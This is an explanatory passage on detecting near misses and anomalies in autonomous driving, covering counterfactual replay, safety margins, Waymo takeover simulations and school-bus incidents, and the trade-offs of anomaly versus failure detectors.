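Even with plenty of data, how often a fleet's cars hit pedestrians who don't jump is a poor guide to what would have happened to those who did. Suppose the fleet's logs contain 10,000 close passes. In 100 of them the pedestrian jumped, and the car touched nobody. In the other 9,900 the pedestrian stayed put, and the car touched one. The logged collision rate without a jump is therefore 1 in 9,900. The rate for the 100 who jumped could have been very different if they had stayed put, because nearly all the people who did stay put had no need to jump.

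For this reason, Dietterich says that detecting near misses requires a causal model, which describes how each thing depends on its causes. Software can then remove the jump without changing the car's speed, the wet road or the pedestrian's starting position. He names the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality as the formal basis for the calculation.

Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. An association question is about what tends to occur together, such as how often collisions occur among pedestrians who stay put. An intervention question is about the effect of a change, such as how often collisions would occur if something stopped pedestrians in general from jumping. A counterfactual question is about a particular event that has already happened, such as whether this car would have hit this pedestrian if the pedestrian hadn't jumped. Answers to the first two kinds,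 which are easier, don't generally determine the answer to a counterfactual question.

### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances of the event from everything in the log, including what happened later. Action changes one thing. Prediction works out what would have happened in those circumstances with that change.

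Write g for the smallest gap, j for the length of the jump, and d for the gap there would have been if the pedestrian had stayed put. A very simple causal model of the pass is:

g = d + j

The log contains g and j but not d. Abduction gives d = 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 m. The action step sets j to 0. Prediction then gives g = 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 m, which breaks the two-metre rule by 1.4 m.

With imperfect sensors, abduction gives a probability distribution for d instead of a single number. If the estimate of the jump has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the gap is known exactly, d follows a bell curve centred on 0.6 m. The replay then almost certainly breaks the rule and has about a 2 percent chance of ending in contact.

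The equation also assumes that the car would have held its course, but with a person still in the road, it might have braked or swerved. A serious replay therefore runs the car's own software on the changed scene, which usually only the car's makers can do.

Abduction is the easiest step to leave out. Suppose a robotaxi estimates a 30 percent chance that a person at the kerb will step out. If engineers start a simulation at that moment, the person steps out in about 30 percent of the runs. But the log shows that the person did step out, so they must step out in every replay of this event.

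Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, measured how much this omission matters in driving world models, which are neural networks that generate the video a car's camera would record if the car took a given path. Developers have presented several of them as capable of counterfactual prediction. The usual method gives the model a different path for the car and the recording up to some moment, but leaves out the rest of the recording, so the generated video may lack a vehicle that later came out of a side street.

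Real driving can't show what would have happened on another path, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, which can rerun a scene with one thing changed. They built 186 cases, each with 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. In every case another vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked. They ran each scene once as the original event, once with the car speeding up, slowing or stopping, and once with that changed path but without the other vehicle's manoeuvre. Their score compares a model's video with the two changed-path runs, and is 0 if the video matches the run without the manoeuvre and 1 if it matches the run with it.

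They then added the missing evidence to two existing models without retraining them. Their program estimates how far away each recorded pixel was and calculates where it would appear from the car's new position. The model then fills in the rest.

| | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, history only | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| All cases, with the rest of the recording | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Side-street cases, history only | 0.29 | 0.25 |
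| Side-street cases, with the rest of the recording | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In a separate check, pixels from half a second too early scored only about 0.4, so the timing of the evidence matters, even though pasting real pixels into a video could raise its score for trivial reasons. A safety team that ran such a model on its logs in the usual way would often get a smooth video of a safe street, without the vehicle that caused the near miss.

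### How large a change to allow

Dietterich's definition doesn't limit how much an event can be changed, so every event is a near miss if the change is large enough. For example, a robotaxi that passes someone waiting five metres away would have hit them if they had sprinted into its path. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) concede that any simulated test could in theory end in failure if the changes were unrealistic enough.

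The number of steps k also matters, because small changes grow with time. A car that heads one degree further left is 17 cm off its original line after 10 m and 1.7 m off after 100 m. If a replay starts ten seconds before the event instead of one, a barely noticeable change can put the car on the pavement.

One response is to search for the smallest change that causes a failure and use its size as the score. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, do this for mistakes by other road users. They describe each type of mistake with a single number λ, its intensity, which works like a knob. For a distracted driver, λ is how long the driver goes without noticing anything new. For a driver who might ignore a stop sign, it is the probability of doing so. At λ = 0 the replay stays close to the original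 event. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest intensity at which a collision becomes more likely than some small threshold ε:

λ* = the smallest λ for which P(collision | λ) > ε

Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both moving at 10 m/s when the robotaxi brakes. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 10 m for every second the driver behind takes to react. With a gap of 15 m and a normal reaction time of one second, an extra half-second of distraction would use up the gap, so the margin is 0.5 seconds. With a gap of 25 m, the margin is 1.5 seconds. Neither event involves a collision or even a close approach, but the margin in the first is a third of that in the second.

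A regulator or insurer can estimate the margin without the car's software. Zanardi and colleagues, two of whom worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, suggest replaying the event once with a car that doesn't react to the mistake and once with one that reacts as well as possible. The true margin lies between the two results. If the pedestrian in the opening example could have jumped at most 0.2 seconds later with the unresponsive car and 0.9 seconds later with the perfect one, the range is wide, but even 0.9 seconds is a short margin.

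Zanardi and colleagues simulated five types of mistake. More intense mistakes led to more collisions, and a deliberately worsened driving policy had smaller margins, as expected. Surprisingly, margins showed no clear trend with speed, although the predicted collisions were more severe at high speed. A small margin should therefore be reported with an estimate of how severe the collision would be.

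Margins for different mistakes are hard to compare. Half a second of distraction and a 10 percent chance of running a stop sign are both small numbers, but in different units. Converting each change to a probability puts them on one scale:

score = Σ P(change) · P(failure | change)

The sum runs over the changes under consideration. With invented probabilities, and assuming that each change would certainly lead to a failure, four events compare as follows:

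| Event | Change that would have caused a failure | Probability of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian jumps out of the way | The pedestrian doesn't jump | 0.3 |
| A car follows the braking robotaxi at 15 m | Its driver is distracted for at least half a second | 0.03 |
| A driver stops at a stop sign as the robotaxi crosses | The driver ignores the sign | 0.005 |
| A person waits on the pavement | The person runs into the road | 0.00001 |

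The last event is still a near miss in the loosest sense, but it rightly drops to the bottom of the reviewer's list. The probabilities are hard to find. Zanardi and colleagues propose estimating them from insurance claims and from the mistakes by other drivers that autonomous cars record every day. Claims cover only mistakes that ended in damage, so a team that relied on them alone would not know how often people make the same mistakes without causing damage.

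Software also has to choose whose behaviour to change, and a busy junction may contain twenty road users. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the one whose behaviour did most to keep the scene safe. For two vehicles whose paths cross, they calculate:

danger score = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a vehicle that would reach the crossing point half a second before or after the car scores 10, and one that would reach it 3.5 seconds before or after scores 2.5. The program then changes only the highest-scoring road user's path so that it reaches the crossing point at about the same time as the car. A learned traffic model controls how everyone else reacts.

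In longer simulations, 22.7 percent of the resulting scenes ended in a collision, compared with 12.3 percent for the best earlier method, and the paths stayed closer to recorded ones. This is a good result for Jing and colleagues, who want difficult test scenes. A team that reviews logs could use their method of choosing the road user, but a higher collision rate isn't in itself an improvement for that team, because the program steers the road user towards a collision.

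### The same emergency stop in every frame

Engineers can avoid both the search and the probabilities by making the same severe change every time. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) assumes that the vehicle in front brakes hard. The driver behind carries on for a one-second reaction time, keeping any acceleration, and then brakes too. In the main version, both brake at 6 m/s².

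Two cars are travelling at 12 m/s, 14 m apart, when the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 m. The rear driver reacts after 1 s and brakes equally hard. If the rear car holds its speed until the driver reacts, it covers 12 m in that time and another 12 m while braking, which leaves a gap of 14 + 12 − 24 = 2 m. If it is accelerating at 1 m/s², it covers 12.5 m before the driver reacts, reaches 13 m/s and needs another 14.1 m to stop. The gap would then be 14 + 12 − 26.6 = −0.6 m, so the cars collide. Time to collision is infinite at the start in both cases because the cars have the same speed.

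Laughter applied the test to 745,540 frames of vehicles following one another on an expressway in Nanjing. Time to collision was infinite in 51.2 percent of the frames. The imagined emergency stop caused a collision in 14.7 percent of all frames, and in 7.6 percent of those where time to collision was infinite. Even among frames with more than 1.5 seconds to collision, the stop caused a collision in 14.3 percent.

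These percentages measure frames, not separate near misses. At the recording's 24 frames per second, one driver who stayed too close for ten seconds would add 240 frames. The data amount to about 8.6 hours of following, of which 76 minutes failed the test. By Pearl's distinction, the calculation also concerns intervention, since it starts from each frame and ignores what the log shows afterwards.

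The result depends heavily on the assumed stop. Laughter tried 27 combinations of braking rates and reaction times. Among expressway frames that time to collision rated as safe, the share that ended in an imagined collision ran from 0.3 percent with the gentlest assumptions to 66.4 percent with the harshest. A fixed worst case doesn't solve this size-of-change problem, but it does make the choice visible and the same for every vehicle. A team can then still compare one stretch of road with another, provided that the ranking doesn't change with the assumptions. When Laughter ranked lanes by their average risk, different assumptions often gave substantially different rankings.

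Laughter could not control when drivers in Nanjing braked, so it also simulated 4,200 emergency stops with a following driver who reacted. The formula predicted contact in 16.5 percent of the stops, but contact occurred in 30.2 percent. The simulated drivers braked more gently than 6 m/s². The formula was better at ranking the events, since its predicted smallest gaps had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the simulated ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

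### Undoing a safety driver's takeover

The size of the change is much less of a problem when someone's action ended the event, because the natural change is to remove that action. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel, along with 65,000 miles without one. Whenever the driver took over, Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done if left alone.

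They gave the software the car's position and speed just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. They used the version that had been running at the time, since later versions had benefited from these same events. Then they checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.

An overlap could appear in the replay even when a real driver would have avoided the collision. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car slows and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it, though a real driver would probably have braked. When the engineers found an overlap, they therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movements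 with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.

The simulations produced contact after 27 takeovers, less than 0.1 percent of the total, which implies more than 27,000 takeovers. A team that counted every takeover as a near miss would have recorded about a thousand for each one that might have ended in contact.

Of the 47 contacts, 18 were actual and 29 were simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts after a takeover, which the simulation showed would have been somewhat worse without it. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag, and five of those happened only in simulation. Most of the evidence about the worst events therefore came from the replays. In one, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car could brake only from 44 to 31 mph before the collision.

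The outcome of a replay could depend on a single assumption about another driver. Late at night, a vehicle in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car. In the replay, the Waymo car stops completely and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had assumed an alert driver, the event might not have been on the list.

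The procedure also tends to undercount contacts. Engineers modelled other people's reactions only where the first replay showed an overlap, so this step could remove a contact but never add one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless replays would have ended in a collision if another driver had looked away at the wrong moment. A fleet without safety drivers has no takeovers to undo, so engineers have to look for other people's evasive actions instead, such as the pedestrian's jump.

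### Changing simulated near misses to find new failures

Replay can also start from events in simulation. Developers run many simulated tests, and most end without a failure. Naziri, Stocco and two co-authors built Foresee, a tool that searches the successful tests for near misses and reruns them with changes.

Foresee first looks for moments when another road user came near the car, crossed its path, or would have come within two metres if the car's speed or direction had been slightly different. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest. It then makes four variants of each clip, either by replacing the nearest vehicle with a similar model or changing its steering, and runs them to see whether the car crashes.

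The tests used two research driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, on routes that each had already completed without a failure. Naziri and Stocco compared Foresee with random clips and with SelfOracle, an anomaly detector that picks the moments when the camera images look least like its training data. With 10-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average number of collisions was:

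| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| By SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| By Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

The advantage is large for InterFuser and slight for TransFuser. With InterFuser, Foresee found about 94 collisions from 274 moments, while choosing moments by closeness alone led to 30 from 335. An exhaustive search that changed the scene around every second of every InterFuser test found 233 collisions. Foresee found about 40 percent as many, but it found 14.6 per hour of computing, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

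Many of the failures began at moments that would count as safe under a proximity measure. In tests where the car turned right across traffic, some collisions developed from encounters in which the time to collision was more than 30 seconds. Naziri and Stocco trained a classifier to predict which encounters would lead to a failure, using the time to collision, distance and relative speed. Only 12 to 41 percent of the encounters it flagged led to a failure, depending on the type of test.

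The best example of an unobserved failure mode came from Apollo, an industrial driving system. When a nearby vehicle edged into Apollo's lane, the system planned a sharp swerve and its steering began to swing from side to side. The swings could grow until the car left its lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench. This never happened in the original tests because no other vehicle came close enough to trigger it.

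Some of the changes may not have been small. Swapping one car for a similar one is a small change, but Foresee draws the new steering angle at random from the entire range the simulator accepts. Any driver would struggle to respond to a vehicle that suddenly turns its wheels as far as they go, so a reviewer should check how each collision came about before treating the original event as a near miss.

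### What a replay cannot settle

The longer a replay runs, the more it depends on guesses about how other people would have reacted. Zhang and colleagues limited theirs to one second because drivers take about that long to notice something and respond. Beyond that, recorded behaviour becomes unreliable. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down keeps walking in the replay because they did so in the recording. Zhang and colleagues collected only ten cases with pedestrians, too few for a separate result, so their figures don't cover the opening example.

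A model of human reactions solves this problem only if it is accurate. In an early version of the simulation of emergency stops, Laughter used a standard model of how drivers follow one another, with its default settings. The simulation produced no contacts because the model keeps very large gaps. An engineer who replayed real near misses with this model would conclude that all of them had been harmless.

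A change can also create encounters that the log does not contain. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) deals with this in videos of simple colliding objects. Removing one object can allow two others to collide, because it had been knocking one of them off course. The paper suggests treating any two objects that both hit the removed one as candidates for a new collision. On a street, a pedestrian who doesn't jump might make the robotaxi swerve towards a cyclist it would otherwise never have approached.

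Other causes leave no trace in the log. The outcome of a replay in which the car swerves behind a bus depends on whether anyone was there. If the bus blocked the cameras throughout, the recording fits an empty road and a waiting child equally well. Zhang and colleagues use the world model to fill in such regions, which may give a plausible result but is not evidence of what was on that street.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual undecided. Suppose some robotaxis sound a warning tone when a pedestrian is in their path, and half of the pedestrians jump out of the way whether or not they hear it. The tone may make no difference, with half of all people alert enough to jump anyway. Or it may alert the half who would otherwise have stayed put and make the other half freeze. Both explanations predict the same results. Now suppose a pedestrian heard the tone, jumped and escaped,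 and engineers want to know whether she needed it. If they replay the event without the tone, she jumps clear under the first explanation and stays in the car's path under the second.

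## How near misses and anomalies differ as warnings

Margins, event grades and replays all require somebody to define failure first. An anomaly detector needs only a model of normal operation, so a team can switch one on before agreeing on a list of hazards. But it will flag many harmless events and miss many dangerous ones that fit the model.

### The anomaly score

After each action, the system predicts the next state. Dietterich combines this prediction with the sensor model to get the probability of the next observation:

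P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the result:

anomaly score = −log P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

With natural logarithms, an observation with a predicted probability of 1 scores 0, and each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the system already divides by this probability when it rescales its belief state. In the earlier example of a person at the kerb, the robotaxi gave a lean towards the road a probability of 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135, so it scores 2.0. If the person had stood upright, the score would have been about 0.15.

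Neither formula refers to failure, but a near miss can only be defined in terms of failure states or utilities. If a safety team widened the two-metre rule to three metres, the list of near misses would change while every anomaly score stayed the same.

The score also takes the system's own action as given. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped bus, its model predicts that the bus will slide past the side window, and images that match this prediction get a low score. The detector can therefore miss a bad decision whose consequences the model predicted.

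Any particular camera image is extremely improbable, even one of an ordinary street, so practical detectors compare its score with the scores of other images or score a compressed description of the scene. Dietterich still lists high-dimensional data such as images among the main difficulties. His group tested eight published algorithms on a common set of problems. Isolation forest, which looks for data points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, did best. Two methods that draw a boundary around the normal data did worst, and the other five were about equal.

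### When the two disagree

An event can be a near miss, an anomaly, both or neither:

| Combination | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss and anomaly | A mattress slides off a lorry and the robotaxi behind stops half a metre short | Review it first, and look for a failure mode that nobody has listed |
| Near miss only | The robotaxi follows another car too closely, as many drivers do | Change how the robotaxi drives |
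| Anomaly only | A carnival float crosses a side street 80 m away | Check the sensors and the model, and leave the driving alone |
| Neither | The robotaxi waits at a red light | Review a small random sample |

The anomaly score can rank the two middle cases badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model assigns tailgating a probability of 0.2 per trip, which gives it a score of 1.6, and each trip with tailgating has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a collision. The carnival float has a probability of one in a million and a score of 13.8, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a collision. Over a million trips, tailgating would cause about 20 collisions, while the float would appear about once and almost certainly cause none. A reviewer who sorted the log by anomaly score would open the float first and might never reach the tailgating.

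The tailgating scores 1.6 only when the short gap first appears, so even that score overstates how easy it is to detect. Once the robotaxi is close behind another car, the model predicts that it will still be close a tenth of a second later, so the score falls to nearly 0 while the danger continues. A gap that shrinks smoothly might never get a high score.

Retraining makes this worse. If a team regularly updates its model of normal operation with recent data, the detector gradually stops flagging whatever keeps happening. This is useful when the recurring event is harmless, such as a carnival float, but the detector also stops flagging recurring faults that are no less dangerous than before.

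Anomalies also take reviewers more work to diagnose than near misses. A near-miss detector identifies the failure that the system approached, while an anomaly could come from a broken sensor, an outdated model or something new in the world. Dietterich gives the example of a network of more than 500 automated weather stations in Africa, where an improbable combination of temperature and humidity shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is broken. His solution scores several views of the same data, such as each sensor's history, pairs of sensors, and each station against its neighbours, and then infers which broken sensors would best explain all the scores. If the combination is odd but the temperature record looks normal, the humidity sensor is probably at fault. The possible explanations for an anomaly on a street are much harder to list.

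### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which adds that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

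The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence, because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents the district had documented. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. None of the reported incidents involved a collision. They were all failures if a robotaxi's specification requires it to obey traffic law. If only hitting somebody counts as a failure, the best candidates for near misses are the incidents with a child in the road or about to enter it. In one of these, on 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus.

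Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which manufacturers must file when they recall a product. The cars' software tries not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 police citations to this behaviour, updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December.

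That fault can't easily explain every incident. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, before the wide deployment, and Atlanta's count starts in May. The incidents also continued after the fix, with at least four more violations in Austin by January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

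One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

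The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that it is also investigating another incident, on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents happened after the fix but has not yet established why. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

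An anomaly detector in the car would probably never have raised an alert. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a stopped bus is familiar, and the anomaly score doesn't assess the decision to drive on. Comparing the cars with human drivers might not have revealed the problem either. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, and on 12 January human drivers did so before and after the Waymo car.

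A rule about failure suits this case much better. Software can search a log for any car that moves past a school bus while the stop arm is out, and Waymo evidently had a similar check. According to the recall filing, its field monitoring found a first event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on, without receiving a citation. In October its engineers were already analysing a rise in the rate of such events. Waymo decided on a software fix 38 days after the first event and finished installing it 18 days later, so detection was not the slowest part.

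The January incident would have been harder to catch. If the car's belief state accepted the remote worker's answer, the log would show a legal pass of an inactive bus, and a near-miss detector that relied on that belief state would find nothing. The bus's own camera did not depend on the car's beliefs. The log did show, however, that the car had stopped and asked about the signals before it passed. A team could use this clue by reviewing every case in which a remote worker's answer overrides a car's hesitation near a school bus.

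### Anomaly detectors against failure detectors

In machine learning, people usually call inputs "out-of-distribution" when they differ from the data used for training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use road signs to distinguish several ways in which a system can be unprepared for an input. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions for which engineers designed a European car. A rare European sign lies within those conditions but may appear in too few training images. The car may also have failed to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training. Their broad definition covers all three cases. A detector that measures only how far an image lies from the training data has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign but little chance of catching the last one, because the training data contained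 plenty of similar images.

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a detector that separates known failures from anomalies. Their four-legged robot points a camera at gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one model to predict the next video frame in successful readings and another to do the same in failed readings, and set a limit on each model's prediction error. The detector labels a video a success if only the success model's error is within its limit, a known failure if only the failure model's error is, and an anomaly if neither is.

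The detector correctly classified about 91 percent of the 45 successes, 92 percent of the 37 known failures and 91 percent of the 53 anomalies when each limit was set so that 90 percent of a separate set of familiar videos fell below it. With the limits raised to 95 percent, more videos counted as familiar and the share of anomalies caught dropped to 77 percent. At the 90 percent limit, the detector caught only about half of the anomalies when the models measured error by comparing pixels instead of compressed descriptions of the frames.

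In this study, the anomalies were less dangerous than the failures. Glare, shadow or blur prevented the robot from producing any reading, whereas a failure was a wrong reading that could hide a dangerous pressure. A detector trained only on successes would not have distinguished the two. The distinction also determines what the robot does next. It zooms in and tries again when the image is blurred, but adds a failed gauge to a list to revisit. Ho and colleagues say that anomaly detection alone is insufficient because it doesn't determine which action the robot should take.

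In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) compared the two approaches more directly. They used one AI model to explain what went wrong in each recorded failure and another to sort the explanations into recurring failure modes, such as following too closely or, for an indoor robot, mistaking a glass door for open space. They then gave the list of failure modes to a monitor, a model that predicts from recent images whether a failure is coming. They compared this monitor with the same monitor without the list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, and a language model used to look for anomalies in descriptions of the scene.

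The F1 score in the table combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 100. "Unfamiliar" means dashcam videos from another collection or, for the robot, a different building.

| Detector | Crash videos, familiar | Crash videos, unfamiliar | Average warning time | Indoor robot, familiar | Indoor robot, unfamiliar | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
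| Monitor with the list | 71.4 | 77.9 | 0.61 s | 77.2 | 50.0 | 1.21 s |
| Monitor without the list | 54.1 | 69.6 | 0.47 s | 67.4 | 40.5 | 0.76 s |
| Trained classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 0.51 s | 78.8 | 22.4 | 1.01 s |
| Anomaly detector | 12.3 | 49.7 | 0.17 s | 40.0 | 27.2 | 1.38 s |

The anomaly detector did worst on the familiar crash videos, probably because most crashes start with ordinary traffic. Two cars approaching a junction look normal until shortly before they collide. Some of its disadvantage may come from working with text descriptions while the monitor saw images, so the comparison between the monitors with and without the list is more reliable. The list alone added 17 points on familiar crash videos and 8 on unfamiliar ones. The monitor without the list was still told to look for danger, and it beat the anomaly detector in all four accuracy tests.

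The list is limited because it comes from failures that have already happened. Gupta and colleagues therefore set aside any failure that fits none of the listed modes, because it may be a new kind. In effect, they run an anomaly detector on only the failures, which flags far fewer harmless oddities than running one on everything a robot sees.

Knowing the failure mode also helped fix the robot. Adding 40,000 training samples from places that matched the list, such as near featureless walls, reduced its failure rate from 46 to 18 percent. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 percent.

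### Why a near-anomaly is not a near miss

*Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (Billet, Travé-Massuvès and colleagues, 2026) defines near-anomalies, which sound like near misses, as samples that are still normal but lie close to the edge of the normal data. The paper's method, CANARI, searches for them among printed circuit boards that have passed their electrical tests. Each board comes with between 18 and 1,139 measurements.

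CANARI compresses the measurements to a few numbers and scores each board with the Christoffel function, a tool for finding the shape of a cloud of data points. Its adjustable degree, n, sets how intricate a shape it can follow. As n rises, the inverse of the function grows fairly slowly for points inside the cloud and exponentially for points outside. CANARI divides the inverse at n = 4 by the inverse at n = 1 and flags a board if this ratio is unusually large for a normal board.

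The "near" in "near-anomaly" therefore means close to being rare. Suppose a voltage has to stay below 5 V, and almost every board in a batch measures 4.98 V. These boards are close to failing the test, but they are typical of the batch. Another component also has a limit of 5 V but normally measures between 3.00 and 3.01 V. A board where it measures 3.02 V could be a near-anomaly, though it is nowhere near the limit. Neither board has been through an event that ended harmlessly, as in a near miss.

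The test of CANARI relied indirectly on a definition of failure, the engineers' pass or fail limits. Billet and colleagues had no labelled near-anomalies, so they altered 10 percent of the test boards to put some measurements close to those limits. CANARI was clearly better at finding the altered boards than an ordinary detector with a second, lower threshold. Its average F1 score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, against 0.34 for the best version of the ordinary detector. But nobody followed real boards to see whether the flagged ones failed later, so the result doesn't yet support the phrase "early failure prediction" in the paper's title. A high growth ratio may still be a useful reason to inspect a board, but it isn't a probability of failure.

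### Which warning comes sooner

An anomaly can appear before any dangerous event has begun. If a robotaxi's brake pressure builds slightly more slowly than usual, a detector can flag it on an ordinary trip with nobody in the road. The same fault can cause a near miss only when the car has to brake to avoid a collision. When a fault changes the readings before it causes danger, anomalies therefore appear days or months before near misses.

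When dangerous behaviour looks normal, the near miss comes before any anomaly, and the anomaly may never appear. The school-bus incidents and the tailgating are examples. Evidence on which warning comes first within a single event is mixed. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the anomaly detector gave the earliest warnings for the indoor robot but the latest for the crash videos, where its 0.17 seconds of warning was too short for a driver to react. Early warnings on average are also less useful when so many of the alarms are wrong.

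Equipment delays can cancel the time gained by detecting a problem early. In recorded videos, the gauge detector made its classifications an average of roughly two to three and a half seconds before a human observer could. When Ho and colleagues tried it on the robot, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot had to send its images over a network to another computer. They considered this acceptable for reading gauges but recommended running the models locally for riskier work.

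A system can also detect a near miss before the event ends. Dietterich argues that a system should project its state many steps ahead and act to prevent near misses, as the aircraft system ACAS X does. Such a system can predict a near miss as far ahead as its dynamics model allows, but only for failures that someone has defined.

### Hazards that nobody has defined

A detector built around collisions can find new causes of collisions. For example, a robotaxi might nearly hit someone because a reflection confused its cameras. The remaining failure probability can rise even if nobody had thought of reflections, provided that the simulator or a later recording shows how close the person was. A near miss can therefore be evidence of a failure mode that had not been observed before.

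Near-miss detection cannot find a kind of harm missing from the definition of failure, such as dragging a pedestrian after a collision. An anomaly detector watching the motors might flag unusual resistance even if nobody had listed that hazard. Anomalies give better warnings of undefined harms, if the harm disturbs something the system measures.

Near-miss and anomaly detectors depend on the same sensors and much of the same model. If the software never registers a child behind a van, neither will flag the child. Reports from passengers and the police, and footage from other people's cameras, can reveal events that both detectors miss, as cameras on school buses in Austin did.

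### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a fleet records a million episodes, of which 100 are true precursors. A detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

true alarms = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0089

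Only about 1 alarm in 112 is correct. Reviewing every alarm for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless episodes.

This arithmetic applies to both kinds of detector, but anomaly detectors usually have the harder task because a street can look unusual in countless ways, most of them harmless. A near-miss detector can discard the carnival float because nothing came close to it. It still produces false alarms when the threshold is too loose or the tracking software estimates a distance incorrectly.

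A false alarm does more harm when it triggers an action. An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a collision from behind, and 9,999 of them would be a hazard. Dietterich lists an autopilot that raised hundreds of unimportant alarms among past failures of teamwork between people and machines. Ho and colleagues first defend a threshold that limits false alarms as more critical for safe deployment, but later write that in safety-critical work false alarms are preferable to missed ones. Either position can be right, depending on how the system responds to an alarm. False alarms are more acceptable when it zooms in on a gauge than when it stops on a motorway.

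### Running both detectors together

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require both detectors to agree. Suppose each catches 90 percent of precursors and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless episodes, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Precursors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Both must agree | 81 | about 100 | 1 in 2.2 |
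| Either is enough | 99 | about 19,900 | 1 in 202 |

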